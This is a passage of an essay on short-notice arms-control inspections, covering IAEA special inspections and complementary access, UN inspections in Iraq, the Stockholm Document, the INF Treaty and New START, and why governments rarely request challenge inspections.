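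The treaty's current status does not prevent governments from inviting each other to visit their test sites. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed states declare these sites and allow voluntary visits. Meanwhile, on September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) explains that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, the method that Washington accuses China of using.

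## Nuclear inspections at short notice: the IAEA and Iraq

The CTBTO cannot yet send inspectors anywhere, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them out every day. It reported more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 locations in 2024. Most were routine inspections under a *safeguards agreement*, in which a state declares its nuclear material to the agency.

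The agency also has two ways to reach places that a state has not declared: special inspections, which it has attempted only twice, and complementary access, which it uses every year.

### What the agency has to say to get in

The special inspection is the older tool. Crail explains in *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe* that the agency can use it when ordinary inspections are "not adequate for the agency to fulfill its responsibilities." The 35-nation Board of Governors may ask for one, but the agency's director general decides. The agency can demand a special inspection without an accusation from a government or a vote by a council.

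On paper, that is simpler than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the model safeguards agreement sets no deadline in hours. The agency and the state must first consult, and the inspectors then go as promptly as possible. The agency must also declare, in effect, that the state's answers aren't good enough. If the state refuses, the board can order it to comply and can report it to the UN Security Council, so a special inspection can turn into an international crisis within weeks.

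Complementary access grew out of the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War. Every year before the war, the agency had concluded that Iraq and the other countries it inspected were engaged "in peaceful nuclear activities," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. After the war, inspectors found that the program was large and had operated partly at sites next to the buildings they used to visit. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

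The protocol requires at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours at a nuclear site the inspectors are already visiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. A team checking fuel at a reactor in the morning could ask to see a locked workshop on the same site before lunch, without having to travel or negotiate entry to the site.

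The agency can request access to assure itself that a site holds no undeclared material, without accusing the state of anything. The protocol bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" checking everything a state has declared, but lets it visit declared places "on a selective basis" (PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* reproduces the clause). A state that receives two hours' notice therefore has no particular reason to feel singled out.

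Complementary access away from nuclear sites looks more like a challenge inspection. The agency usually has a specific question about the location and normally has to let the state answer it before requesting access. The state can also negotiate managed access. If it cannot let inspectors into a place with no declared nuclear link, it may offer samples from nearby instead.

| | Special inspection | Complementary access |
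|---|---|---|
| What the agency must assert | That its information is inadequate | At a declared nuclear site, nothing; elsewhere, usually that it has an unanswered question |
| Minimum notice | None fixed, but the two sides must consult first | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit to the same site |
| Where it applies | States with a comprehensive safeguards agreement | States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol |
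| Use | Romania in 1992; North Korea in 1993, refused | Every year |

Complementary accesses made up only a small part of the 3,000 field checks in 2024, but the IAEA uses this right often enough that a request rarely makes the news.

Iran was an exception. It applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 until early 2021. IAEA (2025) recounts that the agency used complementary access at three undeclared locations in Iran, one in 2019 and two in 2020, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three. But Iran refused the agency's January 2020 request to visit the last two. Inspectors got in that August and September, after the board had called on Iran to cooperate. Access had taken about seven months instead of 24 hours, and the agency learned something only because uranium particles are very hard to clean up.

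### Romania asks, North Korea refuses

The first special inspection took place in Romania at the request of its new government, which wanted the IAEA to verify that the fallen dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had carried out secret experiments to separate plutonium. According to Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Romania made the request in May 1992 and the director general reported the results that September. Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspectorate, notes that the affair made no headlines.

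North Korea declared its nuclear material to the agency in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium did not match the waste from the plant that had produced it, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures missing from the declaration. Both looked like stores for nuclear waste, and North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage, according to a United Nations account. Samples of the waste could have helped show how much plutonium the country had really separated.

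The agency first pressed for a visit to both places on November 30 and December 1, 1992, when its director general, Hans Blix, met North Korea's atomic energy minister in Vienna. In a later statement published by the IAEA, Blix stressed that this was "not a request for a special inspection" but an attempt to take up an earlier invitation. North Korea refused, saying that the buildings were military. Blix formally demanded a special inspection on February 9, 1993, ten weeks after the Vienna meeting, and the board endorsed the demand on February 25. Fifteen days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

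The crisis ended for a time in 1994, when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for American concessions. The inspectors never carried out the special inspection. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still included being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's goals for that year.

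The agency does not appear to have invoked a special inspection since. Heinonen blames part of this reluctance on the board, which decided before the Romanian case that such inspections should take place only on "rare occasions." Some people came to see them as a good option in theory that nobody would ever need. Heinonen reads the phrase as a prediction that the need will seldom arise, because most states cooperate, and thinks the agency should act when it does. Libya and South Korea, for example, had also failed to report nuclear work, but they gave inspectors everything they asked for, so the agency had no reason to invoke a special inspection.

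### Why the agency did not invoke it for Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern province of Dair Alzour. The United States said the following year that the building had been a reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help.

The right to inspect at two hours' notice is of little use if nobody tells inspectors where to go. In Syria, much of the evidence was gone by the time the agency heard the allegation. Satellite images show that within seven weeks of the bombing, Syria removed equipment from the wreckage, demolished what was left and buried it, according to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria also rerouted the water pipes, so that pumps that could have cooled a reactor now fed a civilian treatment plant. The agency complained that governments had not told it about the site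 in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

Syria allowed the agency to visit Al Kibar once, in June 2008. Samples from the visit contained processed uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria then refused to allow another visit to Al Kibar or any visit to three other locations that might have been connected with it. Syria had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the agency had no right to complementary access and could make its requests legally binding only by calling for a special inspection.

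In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (2009), Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt argued that the agency could gain even from a refusal. If Syria turned down a formal demand, the board could find it in breach for that alone, without first proving that the building had been a reactor. They criticized Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, for saying that countries are "innocent until proven guilty." They pointed out that a state can keep inspectors out, whereas a criminal suspect can't simply stop the police from investigating.

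The United States pressed ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, to demand a special inspection. Amano said publicly that the option was open, and in November 2010 he wrote to Syria's foreign minister asking for prompt access, but he never made the demand. This was probably for two reasons. The demand had "backfired" in North Korea and left the agency "gun-shy," according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), and Amano found another way to reach a conclusion. The agency compared the building with known reactors, studied photographs and radar images of the ruins, and calculated that the pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On June 9 the board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

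The board made the finding that a refused special inspection was supposed to make possible, but with weaker support. Many developing countries didn't trust the agency's technical judgment and objected that "very likely" was not strong enough. According to *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs 2011), the agency's experts were virtually certain, and its lawyers had added the qualification. A refusal would have been harder to dispute than an inference from photographs, and the board could have acted on it two years sooner. But a refusal probably would not have changed what happened next, because Russia and China voted against the finding and the Security Council was never likely to act on it.

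In 2011 the inspectors still had no access to the other three locations and could not say what they were for. *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) reported that they got full access to the suspicious sites only in August 2026, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad and American diplomacy with both Syria and Israel. Two weeks later the agency confirmed that Al Kibar had been a reactor under construction and that there were about 73 metric tons of uranium metal at a connected location, including 55 tons made into fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). The case had lasted almost 19 years and was settled only after a change of government.

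### Iran's bombed sites

The agency has not used a special inspection in its current dispute with Iran either. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. By the agency's measure, that was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, but how much of it survived is unknown.

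The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 on September 9 to report it to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible." The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that there was no technical obstacle and that inspectors had long been ready to return. In the previous quarter, inspectors had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

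A special inspection would add little here because Iran had declared the bombed plants, so the agency already has a right to inspect them. Iran is refusing to allow those inspections. Its president has said the country will accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran is treating access as something to trade, and shorter notice would not change that.

### Iraq: no notice at all

Inspectors in Iraq had stronger rights than any of these agreements provide. Security Council Resolution 687 of April 3, 1991, passed after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material usable in nuclear weapons. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could go to any site, declared or not, without warning.

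Iraq soon obstructed inspectors who tried to use that right. On June 23, 1991, a nuclear team arrived at an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, where intelligence suggested that Iraq was hiding equipment for separating uranium. Guards kept the team out for three days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. On June 28 the inspectors arrived unannounced at another military site, near Fallujah. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a line of trucks leaving by another exit. Members of the team drove after the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

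The trucks were carrying parts of *calutrons*, machines that use huge electromagnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb. Once the Security Council had the photographs and the United States was threatening force, Iraq admitted on July 7 that it had been enriching uranium this way. Surprise mattered a great deal because it forced Iraq to move bulky equipment in daylight, where inspectors could photograph it, even though it didn't get them through the gate.

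The second confrontation, in late September, was over documents. A team of 44 inspectors led by the American David Kay searched buildings in central Baghdad and found records of Iraq's nuclear weapons program within hours. On September 24 Iraqi officials demanded the documents back. The inspectors refused, and Iraq held the team in a parking lot, where they slept in their vehicles and gave interviews by satellite phone. After four days, with the Security Council threatening action, Iraq let them leave with the documents.

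The same pattern continued for years. Åke Sellström, a former chief inspector, recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that sanctions, repeated Security Council resolutions and occasional air strikes eventually got results. Iraq's first declaration was three pages long, and a later one had more than ten thousand. Yet UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had given up everything. A few missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax would have threatened Iraq's neighbors, and no inspectorate could search a whole country for them. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The inspectors did not return for almost four years.

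### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002, while the United States was moving an invasion force into the region. Hans Blix, who had demanded the special inspection in North Korea as head of the IAEA, now led UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that had not been inspected before. The IAEA had made another 218 inspections at 141 sites by March 7. Together, the two agencies averaged more than eight inspections a day, about the IAEA's worldwide rate in 2024.

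Access was rarely a problem this time. Blix told the Security Council in February that all the inspections had taken place without notice, that Iraq had almost always opened its sites promptly, and that there was no convincing evidence it had known where the teams were going. On March 7 he said that access was much easier than in the 1990s, which "may well be due to the strong outside pressure." The inspectors' legal rights had been nearly as broad in 1991, when Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, so the main difference was the army on Iraq's border.

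That army probably also shortened the time the inspectors had, since a government can't keep an invasion force waiting indefinitely. Blix estimated that the remaining tasks would take months. Less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

More inspections might not have changed the decision to go to war. The governments that favored war argued that Iraq was hiding weapons where inspectors had not looked, and finding nothing at 411 sites could not disprove that. They did not dispute that inspectors could get into buildings. Sellström thinks that Western intelligence agencies had already lost their objectivity in UNSCOM's time because the West wanted to topple Saddam Hussein, and that they supplied the inspectors with "never-ending stories of non-compliance." Since most of the intelligence came from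 the West, many other governments came to distrust the inspections.

In October 2003 David Kay, now leading the American search for weapons in occupied Iraq, reported that he had found none. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons.

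## Short-notice inspections by quota: from the Stockholm Document to New START

Iraq let inspectors in because it had lost one war and feared another. In the same period, countries in Europe and North America inspected one another's forces at short notice, year after year, without the threat of invasion. Their agreements capped how many inspections each country had to accept, and a host below its cap had very few grounds for refusing one.

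### Exercises that might be invasions

During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact each worried that the other might use a large military exercise as cover for an attack. In 1984, 35 states began talks in Stockholm on rules to reduce that fear. The talks made little progress until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signaled that it would accept on-site inspection.

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), now kept by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), required states to announce any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead. If, for example, a satellite showed tanks gathering where no state had announced an exercise, any participating state could send the host a request with the coordinates of the area. The host had to agree within 24 hours and let a team of up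 to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors could survey the area from the ground and the air for up to 48 hours, using their own cameras. They then had to send their report to all the other participating states.

A request had to give reasons and concern a place where compliance was "in doubt," so on paper it was an accusation. But the host could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons, which made them little more than a formality. The host could refuse an inspection only if it had already received three that year, or one that year from the same state. It could also keep inspectors out of military installations, vehicles and aircraft, so they could count tanks in a field but not look inside them.

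Negotiators spent many hours on the exact procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, they wanted to be sure that an American team flying over the Soviet Union would go exactly where it asked to go. The quota limited the inspections a state received, so three friendly inspections by Warsaw Pact allies in January could have closed Soviet territory to NATO inspectors for the rest of the year. In a statement annexed to the document, states promised not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system, which seems to address this loophole.

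The arrangement was also lopsided because it covered all of Europe but not the United States or Canada, although American forces stationed in Europe could be inspected. American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

The participating states expanded the rules in the Vienna Document of November 1990 and again in March 1992, according to a yearbook from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997). They added a second kind of visit, called an evaluation visit, to check the information each state gives about its forces. In the version archived by CVCE (2005), a Luxembourg research center, each state declares how many military units it has and, based on that number, how many evaluation visits it must accept, so larger armies receive more. The 2011 edition lists topics for the local commander's briefing, and states agreed to review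 and reissue the document at least every five years, according to the OSCE.

### Missile sites and the inspectors who stayed

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on December 8, 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They had three years from the treaty's entry into force to destroy the weapons (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987).

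Short-notice inspections continued for another ten years to check that the missiles had not come back. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the State Department's International Information Programs. This allowed each side 185 inspections in total (60 + 75 + 50) before the right to inspect expired on May 31, 2001. The inspections could take place only at sites listed in the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

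The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not name the site until the team had landed. The host then had nine hours to bring the inspectors there and one hour to brief them. A commander could therefore have as little as ten hours between learning of the visit and the start of the inspection. The host had no right to refuse an inspection of a listed site.

The treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed up to ten inspectors, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. That rule would have helped the team that held a mock chemical inspection in Brazil without a Portuguese speaker. Inspectors had 24 hours, or up to 32 if the host agreed. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile or one of its main parts, but could view anything smaller only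 from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, the host took it and each side kept a print.

The size rule served much of the same purpose as managed access in a chemical inspection. A missile stage is several meters long, so it can't fit in a filing cabinet, and the two sides didn't have to argue during an inspection about whether to open one. The negotiators could settle this in advance because they knew exactly what the inspectors would be looking for.

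Each side also kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on making the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages, and satellite images could not reliably show which missile was inside a closed canister on a railcar.

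Up to 30 resident inspectors therefore monitored, around the clock, what left the plant. They could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant with the host's permission, but "solely as a leisure activity." The American mission at Votkinsk lasted 13 years, according to The Moscow Times (2012).

Resident inspectors don't have to give notice or travel, so they can catch something that is over within hours, before even a fast visiting team could arrive. But they see only one place, and the arrangement was practical partly because very few plants made large missiles.

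### From START to New START

START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, provided for 12 types of inspection and continuous monitoring of missile plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One type was called "suspect-site inspection," but it applied to plants the two sides had agreed on beforehand. START expired in December 2009.

Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and cut short-notice inspections from 28 a year to 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the loss was smaller than it looks, because one new inspection could cover what had previously taken two and Russia had far fewer sites left to check.

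Under New START, each side could make ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with missiles or bombers ready for use, and eight Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots and repair plants. The treaty replaced resident inspectors with a requirement that Russia announce each new solid-fueled missile 48 hours before it left the Votkinsk factory, so that the United States had a chance to observe its departure by satellite (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes both arrangements).

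### One inspection, from notice to departure

The timetable below shows a hypothetical U.S. inspection of a Russian base for intercontinental missiles. It follows the U.S. government's analysis of the treaty, available as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*. It assumes that the team lands as early as the rules permit and that everyone then takes the full time allowed. The treaty sets no time limit for counting warheads or for the journey back, so the timetable assumes 12 hours for the count and 24 for the journey. It leaves out the time needed for the final paperwork.

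| Step | Hours after notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| United States announces a team, without naming the site | 0 | Monday, 8 a.m. |
| Team lands at one of two agreed airports | 32 | Tuesday, 4 p.m. |
| Team leader names the base | 36 | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| Russia freezes movements at the base | 37 | Tuesday, 9 p.m. |
| Team reaches the base | 60 | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
| Briefing ends and inspection begins | 61 | Wednesday, 9 p.m. |
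| Warhead count ends | 73 | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| Rest of the inspection ends | 97 | Friday, 9 a.m. |
| Team is back at the airport | 121 | Saturday, 9 a.m. |
| Team leaves Russia | 145 | Sunday, 9 a.m. |

Russia learns 61 hours ahead that an inspection will start somewhere, but learns the site only 25 hours ahead. Within one hour of learning the site, it must stop moving missiles out, opening silo doors and working on warheads. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host has 24 hours after learning the site before it must start recording which vehicles leave. No American is at the Russian base when these restrictions begin, so for up to 23 hours the United States depends on Russia's good faith and on what its own satellites can see.

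After the team leader names the base, Russia has to report how many of the base's missiles are there. If fewer than half are present, the leader can choose another base or leave without using up an inspection. This prevents a host from undermining an inspection by sending most of the base's mobile missiles out on patrol.

The most important step comes during the briefing, when Russia states in writing how many warheads sit on each missile at the base. The American leader then picks the one missile to open, so Russia has to commit to every number without knowing which one the inspectors will check. The leader can also pick one launcher that Russia says is empty. If it holds a missile, the inspectors may count that missile's warheads too.

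Russia may put a cloth or metal cover over each warhead to hide its design. The inspectors examine the covers beforehand, and the covers must not prevent them from counting the warheads. Meanwhile, some of the team can check the serial numbers of the base's spare missiles against a shared database. At the end, both sides sign a report in English and Russian, in which the Americans may record anything they found ambiguous. The team then either names another site and goes straight there, which uses up another inspection, or leaves the country within 24 hours of returning to the airport.

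Inspectors open only one missile per visit, but the chance of catching a violation grows with each visit. Suppose Russia secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the United States used all ten Type One inspections in a year to open missiles at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. If Russia overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance in a single year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent, but over ten years it would be about 87 percent. A violation small enough to go undetected for long would add few warheads to an arsenal of 1,550, so it would hardly be worth the risk.

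### Why both sides used their full allowance

| Agreement | Notice | Time to site | Yearly quota | Grounds for refusal | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | 36 hours from request to entry into the country | "Without delay" | 3 received, at most 1 from any one state | Quota used up | From August 1987 |
| INF Treaty | 16 hours before landing | 9 hours after team names site | 20, later 15, then 10 | None at listed sites, within the quota | Up to 185 allowed per side by 2001 |
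| New START | 32 hours before landing | 24 hours after team names site | 18 | Temporary exemption in exceptional circumstances | 252 by February 2018, both sides together |

The first American team to inspect a Russian site under New START arrived on April 13, 2011, a week after inspections became possible, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). By the end of that year, each side had made all 18 of its inspections, the department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

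Both countries seem to have kept making 18 inspections a year. In February 2018, seven years after the treaty took effect, the Arms Control Association gave the total as 252, which is exactly 18 a year for each country. Those years included Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the worst relations between the two governments since the Cold War.

The quota probably helped, since an inspection implied no accusation and unused inspections expired at the end of the year. A side that treated inspectors badly could also expect its own inspectors to be treated the same way soon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told reporters that the United States often announced an inspection about a day after Russia announced one.

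Inspectors could visit only the sites that the host had listed, within boundaries drawn on diagrams that the two governments had exchanged in advance. They could not inspect a warehouse a kilometer outside the boundary, whatever satellite images showed. The treaty reduced this problem by giving every missile a serial number and tracking it from the factory onward, so that a missile without a number, or in the wrong place, would itself be evidence of cheating. This works for missiles, which are large enough that a satellite may spot one on the road, but it works much less well for anything small or easy to copy.

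The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe combined a quota with access to undeclared places. It allowed a "challenge inspection" in a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometers, almost anywhere in the territory it covered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*. But the host could refuse if it offered reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons that the treaty limited. Governments gave up the right to refuse only at sites they had declared themselves.

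### A pause, a refusal and an expired treaty

In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume.

When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia declared all of its sites "temporarily" exempt (quoted in Inside Defense). New START permitted temporary exemptions, but they were supposed to be rare. The U.S. government had told the Senate when it submitted the treaty that they were for cases such as an air base busy with a military operation elsewhere or a site damaged by a natural disaster. Nobody seems to have planned for a government exempting every site at once.

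Russia complained that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel, denying it equal access to American sites. A treaty that depends on reciprocity is open to this kind of complaint, sincere or not. Russia then called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission due in Egypt that November. The Arms Control Association recounts that on January 31, 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that it could not certify Russia as complying with the treaty, citing Russia's refusal of inspections.

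President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending the treaty, and formal notice followed a week later. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that the suspension also covered the exchange of data about each side's forces. In response, the Biden administration stopped Russian inspections in the United States on June 1, so neither side could inspect the other. It described the step as reversible (The Washington Times, 2023).

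The two governments inspected each other, as in nearly all the two-party arrangements that Chennery and colleagues counted, so no international agency could step in. The United States still had satellites, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Inspections took place during about nine of the treaty's 15 years.

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea," but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia promised a few days later to stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Putin's offer concerned numbers of weapons, so accepting it would not have brought the inspectors back.

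On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and without agreed limits inspectors have nothing to verify.

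## Why some fast inspection rights were used and others were not

The United States and Russia seem to have made every inspection New START allowed them until the pandemic. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year once the treaty took effect (Mathews 2006, *The First Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

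Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests four reasons why the United States in particular held back from requesting inspections. An inspection that found nothing might clear a guilty state, the accused state might retaliate with its own request, the request might expose intelligence sources, and the accuser might want to avoid a quarrel for wider diplomatic reasons. Other writers point to powerful allies, easier alternatives or the deterrent effect of the right. A good explanation should also explain why governments did use some other inspection rights.

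| Right | Who asks | What they must allege | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty, challenge inspection | A government | A possible violation at a particular place | None |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | That its information about the state is inadequate | Attempted twice, once at the host's invitation |
| Stockholm Document | A government | Doubt about compliance | Regular |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA | Nothing at a declared nuclear site, usually an open question elsewhere | Every year |
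| New START | The other party | Nothing | Full quota in most years before 2020 |
| UN inspections in Iraq | The UN inspectors | Nothing, since the Security Council had already imposed them | Hundreds |

The test ban treaty is missing from the table because no state can use its inspections yet.

### The cost of accusing

The table suggests that governments and agencies use inspection rights more when they don't have to accuse anyone. The Stockholm Document is a partial exception, since a government requesting an inspection had to give reasons for doubting the host's compliance. But Asada notes that the 1994 version of its successor, the Vienna Document, dropped that requirement, probably because requests had become so routine that they no longer worked as accusations.

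Britain foresaw the problem during the chemical weapons talks, and in 1989 it proposed an additional "ad hoc inspection" that any member could request without alleging a violation. According to Asada, developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and they didn't want more visits to their factories. In 2000, South Africa suggested a similar "purely technical exercise" between the routine and the challenge inspection, but it was not adopted either.

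The IAEA's members did adopt something similar, complementary access, in 1997, and the agency has used it ever since. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history offers, but it is imperfect because complementary access also moved the decision to inspect from governments to the agency's staff. Either change could explain why the right gets used.

Public accusations are common, however. The United States named Iran and Sudan at the chemical treaty's review conference in 2003, and it condemned Syria, Iran and Russia at another in November 2018 (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). Governments willing to accuse others in front of the whole membership may avoid challenge inspections because these would test their accusations. A speech can accuse a country in general terms, but a challenge inspection ties the accusation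 to one site, and a few weeks later the inspectors report findings that may not support it.

### The fear of finding nothing

Donald Mahley, the American official responsible for carrying out the chemical weapons treaty, explained his government's reluctance to request challenge inspections in a February 2008 interview, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). He said that knowing a country has a hidden stockpile is of little use until you know where it is. If inspectors go to the wrong place, the country "is going to claim that it has been exonerated," and the United States can no longer list it as a concern.

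A rough calculation shows why this worried him. Suppose an accuser is 80 percent sure that a country has a hidden stockpile. If the stockpile exists, there is a 50 percent chance that it is at the suspect site, and inspectors who go to the right site have a 70 percent chance of finding it. The chance of a discovery is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28 percent. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still be about 72 percent sure that the stockpile exists ((0.8 − 0.28) ÷ 0.72), only 8 points less than before. But much of the public would probably think the inspection had cleared the country.

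Asada thinks American negotiators had this in mind when they opposed letting the treaty's governing bodies rule on violations. A clean report would also make it harder for the United States to justify acting alone against the suspected country. From that point of view, wrongly clearing a country is worse than leaving it under suspicion.

This explanation fits Iran, where the United States named no building in its accusations, and Syria, where inspectors had already found nothing at Barzah. It also fits New START, because nobody expected an inspector who opened one missile to find a violation, and nobody was embarrassed when the warhead count was correct. It fits Iraq less well, because the United States invaded even though hundreds of inspections had found no revived weapons program there. A clean result makes it harder for a government to win support abroad, but it doesn't stop one that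 has already decided to act.

Mahley also doubted that other countries would respond effectively to a proven chemical weapons violation, because they had failed to react to what he considered fairly compelling evidence in other disputes. A country that expects to be harmed if inspectors find nothing, and expects little to change if they find a violation, has almost no reason to request an inspection.

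### Powerful allies

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. They therefore want inspections under a future AI treaty to start automatically, without an accuser.

Syria had such a patron in Russia, but Russia could not have gathered the 31 votes needed to block a challenge inspection. Patrons also did not stop the IAEA from demanding a special inspection of North Korea, China's ally, or the IAEA's board from finding Syria in breach.

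A patron is more useful to a violator after the inspectors have reported, when it can veto action in the Security Council. The prospect of a veto makes discovering a violation less useful to the accuser, which is the problem Mahley described. But it doesn't explain why governments would pass up the chance to discover one, particularly in a case like Syria, where the United States was prepared to act without the Security Council.

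### Retaliation and military secrets

When the United States accused Iran at the 2003 conference, Iran accused the United States in return, partly over the American law that implements the treaty. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so a retaliatory request could have forced the United States to either open a sensitive site or break the treaty. Asada gives the example of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, where Cuba could request an inspection. The United States would be legally bound to accept it, and Cuba, as the host country, would have to help the inspectors get in, which Asada expects it would gladly do.

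Under New START, by contrast, the prospect of a return visit gave each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. States fear retaliation mainly when inspections are rare and hostile. Some members also have less to hide than the United States. The four African states that sent Sudan written questions, for example, had little to fear from an inspection in return. Fear of retaliation explains, at most, why the countries with the best intelligence held back.

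The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the problem more generally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To trust an agreement, a state needs to see enough of its rival's military to be sure the rival is complying. But the same access may show the state where and how to attack. If no arrangement reveals enough to reassure without revealing too much, the rivals keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War.

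The Carnegie Endowment (2011) raises a similar concern about nuclear challenge inspections. It expects secrets about conventional weapons to cause more problems than nuclear secrets, and cites the IAEA's request to visit Parchin, a military complex near Tehran with a possible link to Iran's nuclear program.

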